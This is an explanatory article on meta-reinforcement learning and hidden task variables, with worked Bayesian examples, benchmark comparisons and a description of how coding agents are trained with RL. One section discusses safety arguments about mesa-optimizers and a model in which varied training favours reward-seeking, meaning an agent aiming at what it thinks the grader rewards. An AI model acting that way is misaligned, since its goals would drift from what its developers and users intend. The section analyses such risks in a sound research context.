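# Stated tasks and hidden task variables in meta-reinforcement learning and LLM agent training

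## Tasks, rewards and hidden variables

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on a family of tasks without telling it which one it faces, so the agent has to work this out, largely from the rewards it collects. Developers of language-model agents, which write code or operate websites for a user, also train with RL on thousands of tasks, but they start each task with a written instruction. How closely this training resembles meta-RL depends on how much the agent still has to infer about its task after reading the instruction.

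### A single task

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) illustrates the field with a robot chef that must cook in a kitchen it has never seen. We can define the terms with a much smaller kitchen, a row of five floor tiles with a cupboard at each end. The robot starts on the middle tile, tile 3, and can step left or right. One cupboard holds a pot. Stepping onto the tile in front of it earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. The attempt ends when the robot reaches the pot or after six steps.

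This kitchen is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a task in RL. An MDP consists of a set of states (the five tiles) and actions (left and right), the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states (here always tile 3), a reward function R(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a horizon T, the maximum number of steps. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

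A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from the starting state to the end, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The goal of RL is to find the policy with the highest expected return. When γ is below one, a reward is worth more the sooner the agent gets it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game whose only reward is 1 at the finish, so the agent has a reason to hurry only if γ is below one. In the kitchen, with γ = 0.9 and the pot on the left, the best policy steps left twice and gets a return of 0.9.

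### Many tasks and a hidden variable

If the pot is on the left in half of all kitchens and on the right in the other half, each kitchen is a separate MDP, with the same tiles and moves but a different reward function. Meta-RL assumes a distribution of such tasks and samples from it during training. Beck and colleagues note that, in practice, the tasks usually share their states and actions but differ in rewards, dynamics or starting states.

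The task variable, z, determines the reward function and the dynamics for one draw. Here z is "left" or "right", and the reward function becomes R(s, a; z). If some kitchens also had a slippery floor, z would include that too, because it changes where a step leads. Researchers often use other names for much the same thing. Beck and colleagues call it the identity of the MDP. Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) call it a context in *MATE*, and Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) call it a latent in *LatentGym*, a suite of text games for language models.

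A trial is all the interaction that takes place under one value of z, and it can cover several episodes. The robot goes back to tile 3 after each episode, but the pot stays in its cupboard, and the kitchen changes only when a new trial starts.

z is a hidden task variable if the agent does not observe it and the agent's best behaviour depends on it. If the cupboards have glass doors, the robot's camera shows where the pot is, so z is not hidden. If the doors are wooden, the robot cannot see the pot, and z is hidden. Both conditions are necessary. Suppose the pot were worth a reward of 1 in some kitchens and 2 in others. That number would be part of z, and the robot could not see it in advance, but not knowing it would make no difference because the best route would be the same either way.

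With wooden doors, the tile number no longer contains everything the robot needs. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation instead of the full state. Beck and colleagues describe the structure of this POMDP in meta-RL. The hidden state is a pair, (task, state), such as (right, tile 3). The observation at step t consists of the current state, the previous action and the previous reward, (sₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁). The task stays fixed for the whole trial, so one episode of the POMDP is an entire trial of the original problem. Some researchers call the same construction a contextual MDP, after its unobserved context.

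Most POMDPs outside meta-RL leave the last reward out of the observation. Meta-RL needs it because the reward function is part of what the agent does not know. Suppose the kitchen robot steps left twice, reaches tile 1 and receives a reward of 0. That reward is its only evidence of where the pot is, and it proves that the pot is on the right. Two steps later the robot is back on tile 3, in the same state where it began, but the best action there has changed. A policy that depends only on the current tile cannot treat the two visits differently.

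What the policy needs in addition is a summary of the past. Hwang and colleagues use a standard result here: the best policy in a contextual MDP can be a function of the current state and the agent's belief, meaning the probability it should give to each value of z after what it has seen. Bayes' rule supplies that belief:

p(z | history) ∝ p(z) × p(s₁, r₀ | s₀, a₀, z) × p(s₂, r₁ | s₁, a₁, z) × …

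Each factor is the probability of one observed step if z were the true task. The order in which the evidence arrived does not matter, because the factors can be multiplied in any order. The robot's belief starts at one half for each side. The first step does not change it, because reaching tile 2 with no reward is equally likely in both kinds of kitchen. After the second step, the robot is certain. Outside toy problems, this calculation is usually intractable because it requires the transition probabilities of every possible task. Most meta-RL methods therefore train a network either to approximate the belief or to act directly on the history.

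### Receiving the task or finding it out

Like meta-RL, multi-task RL trains one policy on many tasks, but its policy, π(a | s, z), takes the task variable z as an input. The meta-RL policy, π(a | history), conditions on the history instead.

In a trial of three episodes in the small kitchen, a robot that receives z walks straight to the pot each time and collects 0.9 per episode, or 2.7 in all. A robot with memory but without z can do no better than pick a side in the first episode. Half the time it is right and collects 0.9. Otherwise it has to turn round and reaches the pot on the sixth step, for a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Its first episode therefore returns about 0.75 on average. It then remembers where the pot is and collects 0.9 in each of the next two episodes, for a total of roughly 2.55. A robot with no memory that always steps left averages only 1.35 over the trial. Memory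 therefore recovers most of the return lost without z, and the remaining loss falls entirely in the first episode.

Beck and colleagues accordingly regard multi-task RL as generally easier than meta-RL, and one class of meta-RL methods works by inferring the task and then behaving like a multi-task policy. They add that the task representation has to be informative, a qualification that matters for written instructions. If the robot is told only that it is in "kitchen 17", and kitchen 17 never came up in training, the label is accurate but doesn't help. A multi-task policy may fail in that case, while a meta-RL policy can still explore the kitchen to get the information it needs.

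### Slow training and fast adaptation

Meta-RL contains two learning processes that run at different speeds. The outer loop is the training algorithm, which changes the network's weights over many trials on many tasks. The inner loop is the adaptation that happens within one trial. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced a design in which the agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries its activations forward from step to step. The agent receives observations, actions, rewards and a flag that marks the end of each episode, and it keeps its activations between episodes of the same trial. An ordinary RL algorithm slowly tunes the weights to raise the reward of the whole trial. Afterwards the weights can stay frozen, and the agent adapts by in-context inference, through changes in its activations. In the kitchen example, the outer loop trains the agent to try one side and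 act on the result from then on, because the pot is on the right in only half of all trials and memorizing that location would not help across them. Other methods use gradient updates to change some weights within the trial, but meta-RL for language models has mostly relied on in-context adaptation, with the text of the interaction serving as the memory.

### One training episode of a language-model agent

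*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier RL for language models as a degenerate MDP with a horizon of one step. The prompt is the only state, the model emits one response, and a scorer returns one number. The paper models agentic RL as a POMDP with many steps. Actions include text and tool calls, such as a search query or a shell command, which fetch information or alter the environment.

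*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trains coding agents. In two weeks, 122 training runs used 3.1 million sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that each exist for one attempt or one grading. Each task supplies an issue (a written report of a bug or a missing feature), a code repository frozen at a particular version, a software image with the necessary tools, and a set of tests. The trainer starts a sandbox from the image and gives the model the task. The model writes a command or a file edit, a small program inside the sandbox executes it, and the model reads the output before writing the next one. Files and running processes persist from one action to the next.

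When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch in a separate grading sandbox, and runs the tests. The test results determine the reward, which is zero if the tests fail or the patch does not apply. Finally, the trainer updates the model's weights. Amazon uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task and shifts the weights towards the actions taken in the better ones.

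In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, the coding agent makes tens to hundreds of tool calls and then receives a reward of 1.0 if every test passes and 0.0 if any fails, with no credit for intermediate steps. The environment uploads the tests only at the end. The agent therefore gets no direct information about the reward function until after its last action, whereas a meta-RL agent observes its latest reward at every step. A coding agent can still learn a great deal during the episode, but only from files, error messages and any tests it runs itself.

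Some formal definitions in this literature resemble multi-task RL with a sentence in place of z. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the reward is a function of the instruction and the state, and in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the policy takes a natural-language goal along with each observation. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead conditions the policy on the history of the interaction, as meta-RL does. The two descriptions are compatible because a language model's context contains both the instruction and everything that has happened since. How much the agent needs the history to identify its task depends on how much of z the instruction conveys.

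Task descriptions rarely include everything that determines the reward. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference patches, the known solutions to a standard set of coding tasks, and found that 15 passed or failed depending on the test conditions. Blocking outgoing network traffic was enough to change the result for 11 of them. The reward in a coding task can therefore depend on how the grading machine is configured, which people have no reason to mention in a bug report.

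In ordinary agentic RL, unlike meta-RL, attempts at a task are independent, so each trial is one episode long and a failed attempt can help a later one only through the weights. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) restored the multi-episode structure of meta-RL by linking up to three attempts into one trial and letting the model read its earlier failures.

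### Why the difference matters

Arguments about the goals that broad training might instil in an agent have often used meta-RL as their model. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) warned of mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves search for outputs that score well on some objective, possibly one their developers never intended. They judged meta-RL, including *RL²*, to be the existing research closest to producing such systems. A later Alignment Forum post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, described a DeepMind network that had developed its own learning procedure after RL on a series of related tasks, and presented this as tentative evidence of a strong tendency towards mesa-optimization.

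Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that basic POMDP theory predicts the result. The agent did not know which option gave the highest reward, so its best policy had to depend on history, whatever algorithm the network ran. Shah's inference was correct, and Hubinger agreed that the result was not new evidence for mesa-optimization. By the same reasoning, the agent learned within the trial because it could not see a task variable, in this case which option was best. In the small kitchen, a robot that receives z has nothing left to learn within the trial.

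Not every argument of this type relies on meta-RL. *Physics of RL toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* presents a simple mathematical model in which more varied training environments can favour reward-seeking, meaning behaviour conditioned on what the agent believes the grader rewards. The model's equations include no hidden task. Arguments that do draw on meta-RL, however, assume a setting in which the agent isn't told its task, whereas a language-model agent starts with written instructions.

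## Hidden tasks in classic meta-reinforcement learning

Meta-RL benchmarks differ in which part of the task they hide. In the simplest ones, the agent does not know what earns a reward. In others, it has a description of its goal but does not know how its actions will affect the world.

### A two-armed bandit

A bandit is a row of slot machines, called arms, and the agent pulls one on each turn. Suppose there are two arms. The good arm pays out 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and each arm is equally likely to be the good one. The task variable z is the identity of the good arm. The arms look the same and nothing in the scene changes between pulls, so the agent can infer z only from its past pulls and their payouts.

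Suppose the agent pulls arm A and it pays. Bayes' rule gives

p(A is good | payout) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

A second payout from A raises the belief to 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.988. Each payout from A multiplies the odds that A is good by 9, so two payouts take them from 1:1 to 9:1 to 81:1. Each miss divides the odds by 9, so a payout followed by a miss returns the agent to its starting belief. Pulls of B have the opposite effect, because a payout from B is as likely as a miss from A, whichever arm is good. Unlike the kitchen robot, which knew where the pot was after reaching one cupboard, the bandit agent never becomes certain which arm is good.

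Since both arms are equally informative, the agent never has to give up reward to learn about z, and it should pull the arm that is more likely to be good. In most tasks, learning about z can mean giving up reward. Suppose the agent knows that B gives a reward half the time, while A still gives one with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent thinks A has only a 40% chance of being good. The expected reward from A is 0.42, so B looks better for the next pull. But with ten pulls left, an agent that always pulls B collects 5 rewards on average, while an agent that tries A once, and switches to B if A gives no reward, collects 6. Trying A lowers the expected reward of the first pull by 0.08 but gives the agent information about z. Meta-RL can train an agent to make this trade because it maximizes the return of the whole trial.

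### Running at an unknown speed

In HalfCheetahVel, a standard locomotion benchmark, a simulated cheetah has to run at a target speed v* that differs between tasks, so z is v*. The agent observes the positions and velocities of its own body, including its running speed v, but not v*. In the usual version, the reward at each step is −|v − v*|, minus a small penalty for effort. The body and the ground are the same in every task, so z affects only the reward function.

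Each reward gives the distance to the target speed but not the direction. If the cheetah runs at 1.0 metres per second and gets a reward of −0.5 (ignoring the effort penalty), the target is either 0.5 or 1.5. If it speeds up to 1.2 and the reward improves to −0.3, the target must be 1.5. A capable agent can therefore identify the task early in its first episode. In *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), the agent's returns were high from the first episode and stayed steady in later ones, which fits this.

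Some evidence also indicates where an agent stores this information. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022) plots a trained agent's memory contents in three dimensions for several target speeds, and flat planes roughly separate the speeds, even though the memories were not labelled with speeds during training. The network's activations therefore contained something close to z, but the plot cannot establish how the policy uses it.

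The benchmark becomes much harder if the reward is sparse, meaning it stays at zero until the agent is close to succeeding. At a wrong speed, the agent then can't tell from the reward whether to speed up or slow down. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) trained their cheetah this way in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*. The hidden variable was the same as in the usual version, but the agent had to search for it.

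### Meta-World

Meta-World consists of 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer or moving an object to a target position. It has a multi-task version and a meta-RL version, which allows a direct comparison between a given task and a hidden one. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) lists the 39 numbers that the agent observes at each step. Eighteen describe the gripper and up to two objects, eighteen describe the same things one step earlier, and the last three are the coordinates of the goal. In multi-task RL, the agent sees these coordinates and an identifier for the current task. In meta-RL, the environment replaces the coordinates with zeros.

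z has two parts here: the task family (close a drawer, push an object) and the goal position. The smallest meta-RL benchmark, ML1, uses a single family, so only the goal position is hidden. The reward depends on the distance to the goal, and the arm can home in on it much as the cheetah finds its speed. ML10 and ML45 have 10 and 45 training families, and each tests the agent on five families that it has never practised.

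Recent papers disagree on whether ML10 and ML45 hide the goal. McLean and colleagues, who publish the current version of the benchmark, state that meta-RL zeroes out the goal, and they make no exception for ML10 or ML45. The official documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, says that ML1 withholds goal positions and that ML10 and ML45 withhold task identifiers. Goal positions also vary in ML10 and ML45, but the documentation does not say whether the agent sees them. Najar and colleagues mask the goal in ML1 and include it in ML10 and ML45. Hwang and colleagues also give their agent "task-relevant object and goal information" in ML10, but withhold the task identity. By contrast, *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) masks the goals during evaluation on the ML45 split to force the agent to adapt.

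A reader therefore can't infer what z was from the benchmark's name alone. Trial length also varies. Hwang and colleagues draw a new task for every 300-step episode, so the agent has to identify and perform the task within that episode. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, the agent gets 30 attempts, and the objects and goal return to their original positions each time.

Even when the agent observes the goal, the task is still a hidden variable. Suppose the agent observes an object on the table and a set of goal coordinates. In the "reach" task, the gripper has to move to those coordinates, and in "pick-place" it has to carry the object there. The same coordinates require different behaviour, so the agent needs the reward to tell the two tasks apart.

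The difference in scores between the two versions does not isolate the effect of hiding the task, because the multi-task agents were tested on the tasks they had trained on, while the meta-RL agents were tested on new ones. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) gives the example of an agent that learns to close a drawer in training and has to open one in the test. In McLean and colleagues' experiments, the best multi-task methods succeeded about 85% of the time on MT10, the ten-task multi-task benchmark. Najar and colleagues report success of just over 50% on the held-out families of ML10 and ML45, which they present as an advance on earlier methods. Hidden goals cannot explain this gap, since Najar and colleagues' agent could see the goals.

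McLean and colleagues note that current methods struggle less with ML1, which hides the goal, than with ML10 and ML45. This suggests the new task families account for much of the difficulty. A fair measurement of the hidden goal's effect would require training the same algorithm on the same tasks with and without the goal coordinates. The benchmark already supports this for individual tasks. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide describes two versions of each environment, one with the goal visible and one with it set to zero.

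### Procedurally generated worlds

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) generates millions of tasks from a small set of building blocks. The agent moves through a grid of coloured objects, and each task combines a goal with a set of production rules, which turn some objects into others. In one example, the goal is to get a red circle next to a green circle, but there is no red circle on the grid. The agent has to pick up a blue pyramid and put it down beside a purple square, which replaces the two objects with a red circle. Another rule is a trap that removes an object the agent needs if the purple square ends up next to a yellow circle, and the agent then cannot finish until the environment resets.

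The agent sees only the nearby part of the grid. In Nikulin and colleagues' experiments, it receives neither the goal nor the rules, although other researchers can choose to reveal them. It learns the rules by putting objects together and seeing what happens, and it learns about the goal from the reward for reaching it. The traps make blind trial and error risky, because each useful object exists only once and a wrong combination can ruin the episode. An agent that remembers the mistake can avoid it after the reset, when the objects start in new positions but the rules stay the same.

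XLand-MiniGrid takes its name and system of rules from XLand, the three-dimensional world in which DeepMind trained an agent called AdA. Unlike agents in XLand-MiniGrid, AdA is given its goal. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team explain that a goal in XLand is a condition on the state of the world, written in a synthetic language, and that AdA receives an encoding of it as part of every observation.

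Depending on the task, AdA observes all or only some of the information in the production rules. The designers can hide a whole rule, revealing only that it exists. They can hide one object wherever it appears in the rules. They can also hide the relation in a rule's condition, so that AdA observes which two objects matter but not, for instance, that they have to be near each other. The layout of the world is also unknown at first because AdA sees it through a first-person camera.

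DeepMind trained AdA on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Each trial gave it one to six attempts at a single task, and each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after every attempt, but AdA kept its memory. DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks with its weights frozen and scored the last attempt in each trial. Extra attempts raised the score on over 80% of the tasks, and the second attempt brought the largest gain. When given only one attempt, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single attempts.

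In the task Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA spent its early attempts trying different combinations of objects. After finding the right one, it collected the objects more efficiently, and after eight attempts it scored close to a version that DeepMind had trained further on the test tasks. The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's, especially over the first few attempts. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

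These results are strong evidence that an agent can adapt even when it has already been given its goal, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from discovering hidden rules. The test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, where some rules are visible, and AdA could also improve by remembering where things were or by taking a shorter route.

AdA's ability to adapt depended on its training and its memory. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt in these tasks, but a network that used attention to look back over past steps succeeded. When AdA had trained with at most six attempts, it stopped improving after about 13. Training with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory let it keep improving for longer. When a more expert agent controlled the body during the first attempt and AdA only watched, AdA did better on the remaining attempts than without the demonstration,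 though it did not match the expert. AdA had never trained on demonstrations of this kind.

### How agents infer the task

*RL²* uses a single recurrent network, with no separate component for inferring the task. The network is trained only to maximize return, so if its activations come to encode z, it is because this increases the return.

The reward is an input to this network as well as a training signal, so its scale can affect performance. Meta-World has had two sets of reward functions. In the pick-place task, the older reward rises to around 1,200, while the newer one stops at 10. McLean and colleagues found that *RL²* did much worse with the older set, probably because the network received the raw numbers. They found no significant difference for MAML, which adapts by updating its weights.

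Other methods estimate z explicitly. The training system has access to z because it generated the task, but ordinary meta-RL training does not use this information. Humplik and colleagues use z as a training label, and call it privileged information because the agent never receives it as an input. Their agent has two parts. A belief network learns to predict z from the history, and a policy network chooses an action based on the current state and the belief network's internal representation. After training, the agent no longer needs the labels.

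The labels are single answers, such as "arm A", but the network learns probabilities. In the two-armed bandit, A was the good arm in 90% of the training trials where the first pull was of A and was rewarded. The network's loss is −log b(z | history), where b is the probability it gave to the true z. Giving A a probability of 0.9 minimizes the average loss over these trials. Bayes' rule gives the same probability, and the network learns it without anyone calculating it.

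Humplik and colleagues could also train the belief network on trials from earlier versions of the policy, because the probability of each z depends on what the agent did and what happened next, not on the policy that chose the actions.

They compared this design with a version of *RL²* on locomotion and search tasks with sparse rewards. The agent whose belief network had learned from a description of the task beat the unsupervised agents in all four environments. They also tried other labels, including an arbitrary number for each training task and the actions of an expert trained on that task alone. These helped too, but a structured description, such as the location of the goal, worked best. In a bandit with 20 arms, for example, labels that gave the payout probabilities of all the arms worked better than labels that identified only the best arm.

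In Numpad, their hardest environment, a ball has to roll over the tiles of a three-by-three grid in a secret order, and it earns a reward the first time it completes each longer part of the sequence. The tiles light up while the ball is following the right order and go dark when it makes a mistake. Consecutive tiles in the sequence are adjacent. When the agent had found that the first tile was in the lower left corner and the second was in the middle of the bottom row, its belief about the third concentrated on the neighbouring tiles, so it had learned this adjacency rule as well as which sequences it had ruled out.

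During training, Humplik and colleagues often showed the agent a random part of the sequence, which made the task easier and helped the agent learn useful movements. In the test, the agent saw none of the sequence. The training tasks therefore ranged between a stated task and a hidden one, with part of z in the observation and the rest left for the agent to infer.

Besides estimating z well, an agent has to learn how to act while z is uncertain. PEARL, another meta-RL method, samples a task from its current belief, acts as if that were the true task, and then updates the belief. Humplik and colleagues compared it with their own agent in a search for a target somewhere on a semicircle. PEARL went to one possible location per episode until it hit the target. Their agent swept as much of the semicircle as it could in each episode, skipping parts it had already searched. An agent that knew the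 location would never sweep, so practice at acting on a known z would not produce this behaviour.

Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to XLand-MiniGrid in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent never receives the goal or the rules as input. During training, an extra output has to describe the agent's situation in words, including its position, inventory, goal and next step towards that goal, and the simulator supplies the correct description. This improved learning on many of the 60 tasks. On the two tasks whose results they discuss in detail, describing only the goal and the next step did not help.

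The apparent conflict with Humplik and colleagues' finding that task descriptions make the best labels may come from a difference in settings. Nasir and colleagues report separate results for each task, and each agent appears to have trained on one task at a time. If so, the goal label never changed, so the agent could predict it without inference and learn the goal slowly through its weights, as in ordinary RL.

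### Hidden rewards and hidden dynamics

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides the task variable into c_r, which determines the reward function, and c_d, which determines the dynamics. The standard benchmarks hide different combinations of the two.

| Benchmark | Reward function | Dynamics | Evidence about the hidden part |
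|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Hidden | Nothing to learn | Payouts |
| HalfCheetahVel | Hidden | Same in every task | Rewards |
| Meta-World ML1 | Hidden goal position | Same in every task | Rewards |
| Meta-World ML10 with visible goals | Hidden task family | Differ between families | Rewards and the movement of objects |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Hidden | Hidden rules | Rewards and changes in objects |
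| AdA | Given as an encoded goal | Rules visible, or partly or fully hidden | Changes in objects |

The distinction matters because the agent needs different evidence for each part. Suppose that c_r and c_d vary independently across tasks, that c_d affects only the transitions and that c_r affects only the rewards. The formula for the agent's belief then splits in two:

p(c_d | history) ∝ p(c_d) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀, c_d) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁, c_d) × …

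p(c_r | history) ∝ p(c_r) × p(r₀ | s₀, a₀, s₁, c_r) × p(r₁ | s₁, a₁, s₂, c_r) × …

The first line contains no rewards, so an agent can learn the dynamics just by acting and watching. The second line requires rewards, so exploring without them will not change the agent's belief about c_r unless the two parts are correlated. In Numpad, the lights are part of the dynamics, but they depend on the same secret sequence as the reward, so the agent can learn about the sequence from the lights.

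An agent can also infer one part of the hidden task well and fail at the other. Grigsby and colleagues tested behaviour foundation models, which train without rewards to pursue many possible objectives and work out the current one at test time. They used a nine-by-nine grid in which each cell had its own reward and the cells could be rearranged so that any two might be neighbours. The models adapted to new reward functions when the arrangement was fixed, but their performance collapsed when the training data covered several arrangements.

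To fix this, Grigsby and colleagues added a network that reads the history and learns to predict how the world changes and which action caused each change. It needs neither rewards nor labels for c_d. The models could adapt across arrangements when given its output as an additional input. The network also helped a simulated humanoid copy recorded human movements. Training under varying wind and gravity had raised the humanoid's error under familiar conditions from 117.2 to 132.7, and inferring the dynamics lowered it to 121.5.

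A description of the goal can therefore determine c_r while giving no information about c_d, as it does for AdA when the rules are hidden. A coding agent that sees no reward until after its last action can still learn hidden dynamics from the output of its commands. But it can infer a hidden part of the reward function only from the instruction and from anything in its environment that correlates with the reward.

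## What a written instruction tells the agent

When an agent sees no reward until after its last action, the written instruction is often its best evidence of what will be rewarded. "Fix the crash when the file name is empty" fits few possible tasks, while "improve the login page" fits many. A meta-RL agent can update its belief about the task from words using the same calculation it applies to rewards.

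### Words as evidence

Before the agent reads anything, it has a prior belief p(z) about which task it faces. An instruction x changes this belief to

p(z | x) ∝ p(z) × p(x | z),

where p(x | z) is the probability that a user with task z would write x. Suppose coffee, tea and lemonade are equally common orders, and a customer asks for "a hot drink". Nobody who wants lemonade would ask for that, and coffee and tea drinkers are equally likely to. The belief therefore moves from one third for each drink to one half each for coffee and tea.

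The agent needs a source for p(x | z). In *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), that source is each agent's own instruction policy, which gives the probability of each sentence for a given goal. A listener applies its policy to every possible goal and checks which goals would have led it to produce the sentence it received.

Later evidence multiplies the same product, provided that each new observation depends only on the task, the current state and the agent's action:

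p(z | x, history) ∝ p(z) × p(x | z) × p(s₁, r₀ | s₀, a₀, z) × p(s₂, r₁ | s₁, a₁, z) × …

This is the meta-RL belief with one extra factor. If only one task could have produced x, the factor is zero for every other task, and the agent knows its task just as a multi-task policy that receives z does. If users would write x equally often for every task, the factor cancels out and the agent has an ordinary meta-RL problem. Most instructions fall between these two cases.

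*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) uses this kind of product for an observer who infers two agents' goal by watching them. The observer gives each goal a starting weight based on the prior and the instruction, then multiplies that weight by the probability of each action it sees. The starting weight also depends on whether there was an instruction, so the lack of one can be evidence about the goal.

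A language model can't list every task a user might have in mind. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) approximate the belief about the user's intent with a few guesses. In their question-answering experiments, a language model proposes five possible intents and scores each from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the conversation. They convert these scores into probabilities instead of using the model's own word probabilities, because those often shift with typos and the length of the text. The method is practical, but the user's real intent may not be among the five.

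### Uncertainty that matters

The usual measure of remaining uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), in bits. Two equally likely tasks give 1 bit, and each doubling of their number adds another. Entropy treats all unknowns alike, whether or not they affect what the agent should do.

Suppose the small kitchen with the hidden pot also has twenty drawers, each equally likely to hold forks or spoons. The robot now lacks 21 bits of information about its kitchen. A note listing the contents of every drawer would supply 20 of them but wouldn't help the robot reach the pot. If the note instead named the pot's cupboard, it would supply only one bit, but the robot would need no other information to reach the pot.

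The value of information measures this difference. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for an assistant that can either act or first ask a question. Let b be the agent's belief and U(z, a) the utility of action a when the task is z. The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best action:

V(b) = maxₐ Σ_z b(z) U(z, a).

A question q can receive various answers y, and each would change the belief to some b_y. The value of the question is the average value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now:

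VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b).

For an agent with accurate beliefs, this number is never negative, because the agent could always ignore the answer. It is zero if the same action is best whatever the answer is. In the kitchen, knowing the contents of the drawers is worth zero. Knowing the pot's location is worth about 0.15 over a trial of three episodes, which is the difference in return between a robot that receives z and one that has to search.

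The calculation also accounts for stakes, through U. Dong and colleagues had agents play two guessing games. A correct guess earned 1 in a game with 100 animals, and a correct diagnosis earned 10 in a game with 15 diseases. If all candidates were equally likely, the agent would start with 6.6 bits of uncertainty about the animal and 3.9 about the disease. Learning the answer would raise its expected utility by 0.99 in the animal game and by about 9.3 in the medical one, so an agent guided by uncertainty alone would put its effort into the game where the answer is worth less.

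Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two criteria on a benchmark of ambiguous questions. One version of their assistant chose clarifying questions by the expected improvement in its final answer, and the other by the expected fall in entropy. With a small open model, the first version reached its best score of 0.55 out of 1 after an average of 5.6 questions. The entropy version asked as many as nine and stayed just below 0.54. The scores are close, so the stronger result is that many of the extra questions did not improve the score.

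The distinction also applies to exploration in meta-RL. In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) built a grid world in which the agent can see which of four locations is its goal but does not know where the buses go. Four coloured buses lead to places near the four goals, in one of 24 possible arrangements, so the agent lacks about 4.6 bits of useful information. The destinations of the grey buses are also unknown, but the agent never needs a grey bus to reach a goal efficiently. Each trial begins with an exploration episode that doesn't count towards the score.

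During training, DREAM gives each problem an identification number and learns to compress it, keeping only the information that helps a policy earn reward. A separate exploration policy then learns to recover this compressed information from experience. The trained agent rode all the coloured buses, ignored the grey ones and, in the next episode, went straight to the right bus. Two methods that trained exploration and exploitation together on the final reward did no better than an agent that never explored. Early in training, their agents had not yet learned how to use the bus routes, so discovering the routes did not increase their reward. Training can therefore fail to teach an agent to look for information even when that information would be useful.

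Even relevant information may not be worth collecting in full. Suppose there are 1,024 slot machines in two equal groups. In one group, the best machine pays with probability 0.90 and the rest with probability 0.89. Every machine in the other group pays with probability 0.1. If each machine is equally likely to be the best, identifying it takes 10 bits. Identifying the better group takes only one bit, and any machine in that group pays with a probability within 0.01 of the best. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, turn this trade-off into a learning rule. Their agent chooses a target action by minimizing the number of bits it would need to learn plus β times the expected squared shortfall in reward, and it revises the target as it learns more. The designer sets only β, which determines how much a shortfall matters.

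### Five pulls with and without an instruction

The two arms of the bandit pay out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that knows which arm is better can pull it all five times, for an expected 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 payouts.

An agent that isn't told which arm is good should pick its first arm at random and then choose whichever arm most of its results favor, counting a miss from one arm as a point for the other. Its first pull has an expected payout of 0.5. After one result, its preferred arm is the good one with probability 0.9, so the second pull has an expected payout of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The expected payouts for the five pulls are 0.50, 0.82, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.88, or about 3.90 in total. An instruction that always names the good arm therefore adds about 0.60 payouts, two thirds of which come from the first pull. However many pulls followed, the gain would never exceed 0.63, because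 the agent soon finds the good arm without the instruction.

The third pull is no better than the second, even though the agent has seen another result by then. Suppose A gives a reward on the first pull and the agent pulls A again. On average, the second result removes about 0.2 bits of uncertainty. If A gives another reward, it is still the better choice, and if it doesn't, the two arms are equally good choices. Neither result makes B the better choice, so the information can't improve the third pull. It can improve the fourth, because the second and third results together can outweigh the first. A calculation that covers only the next decision would miss this benefit. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method, which assumes that the agent will act immediately after the next answer.

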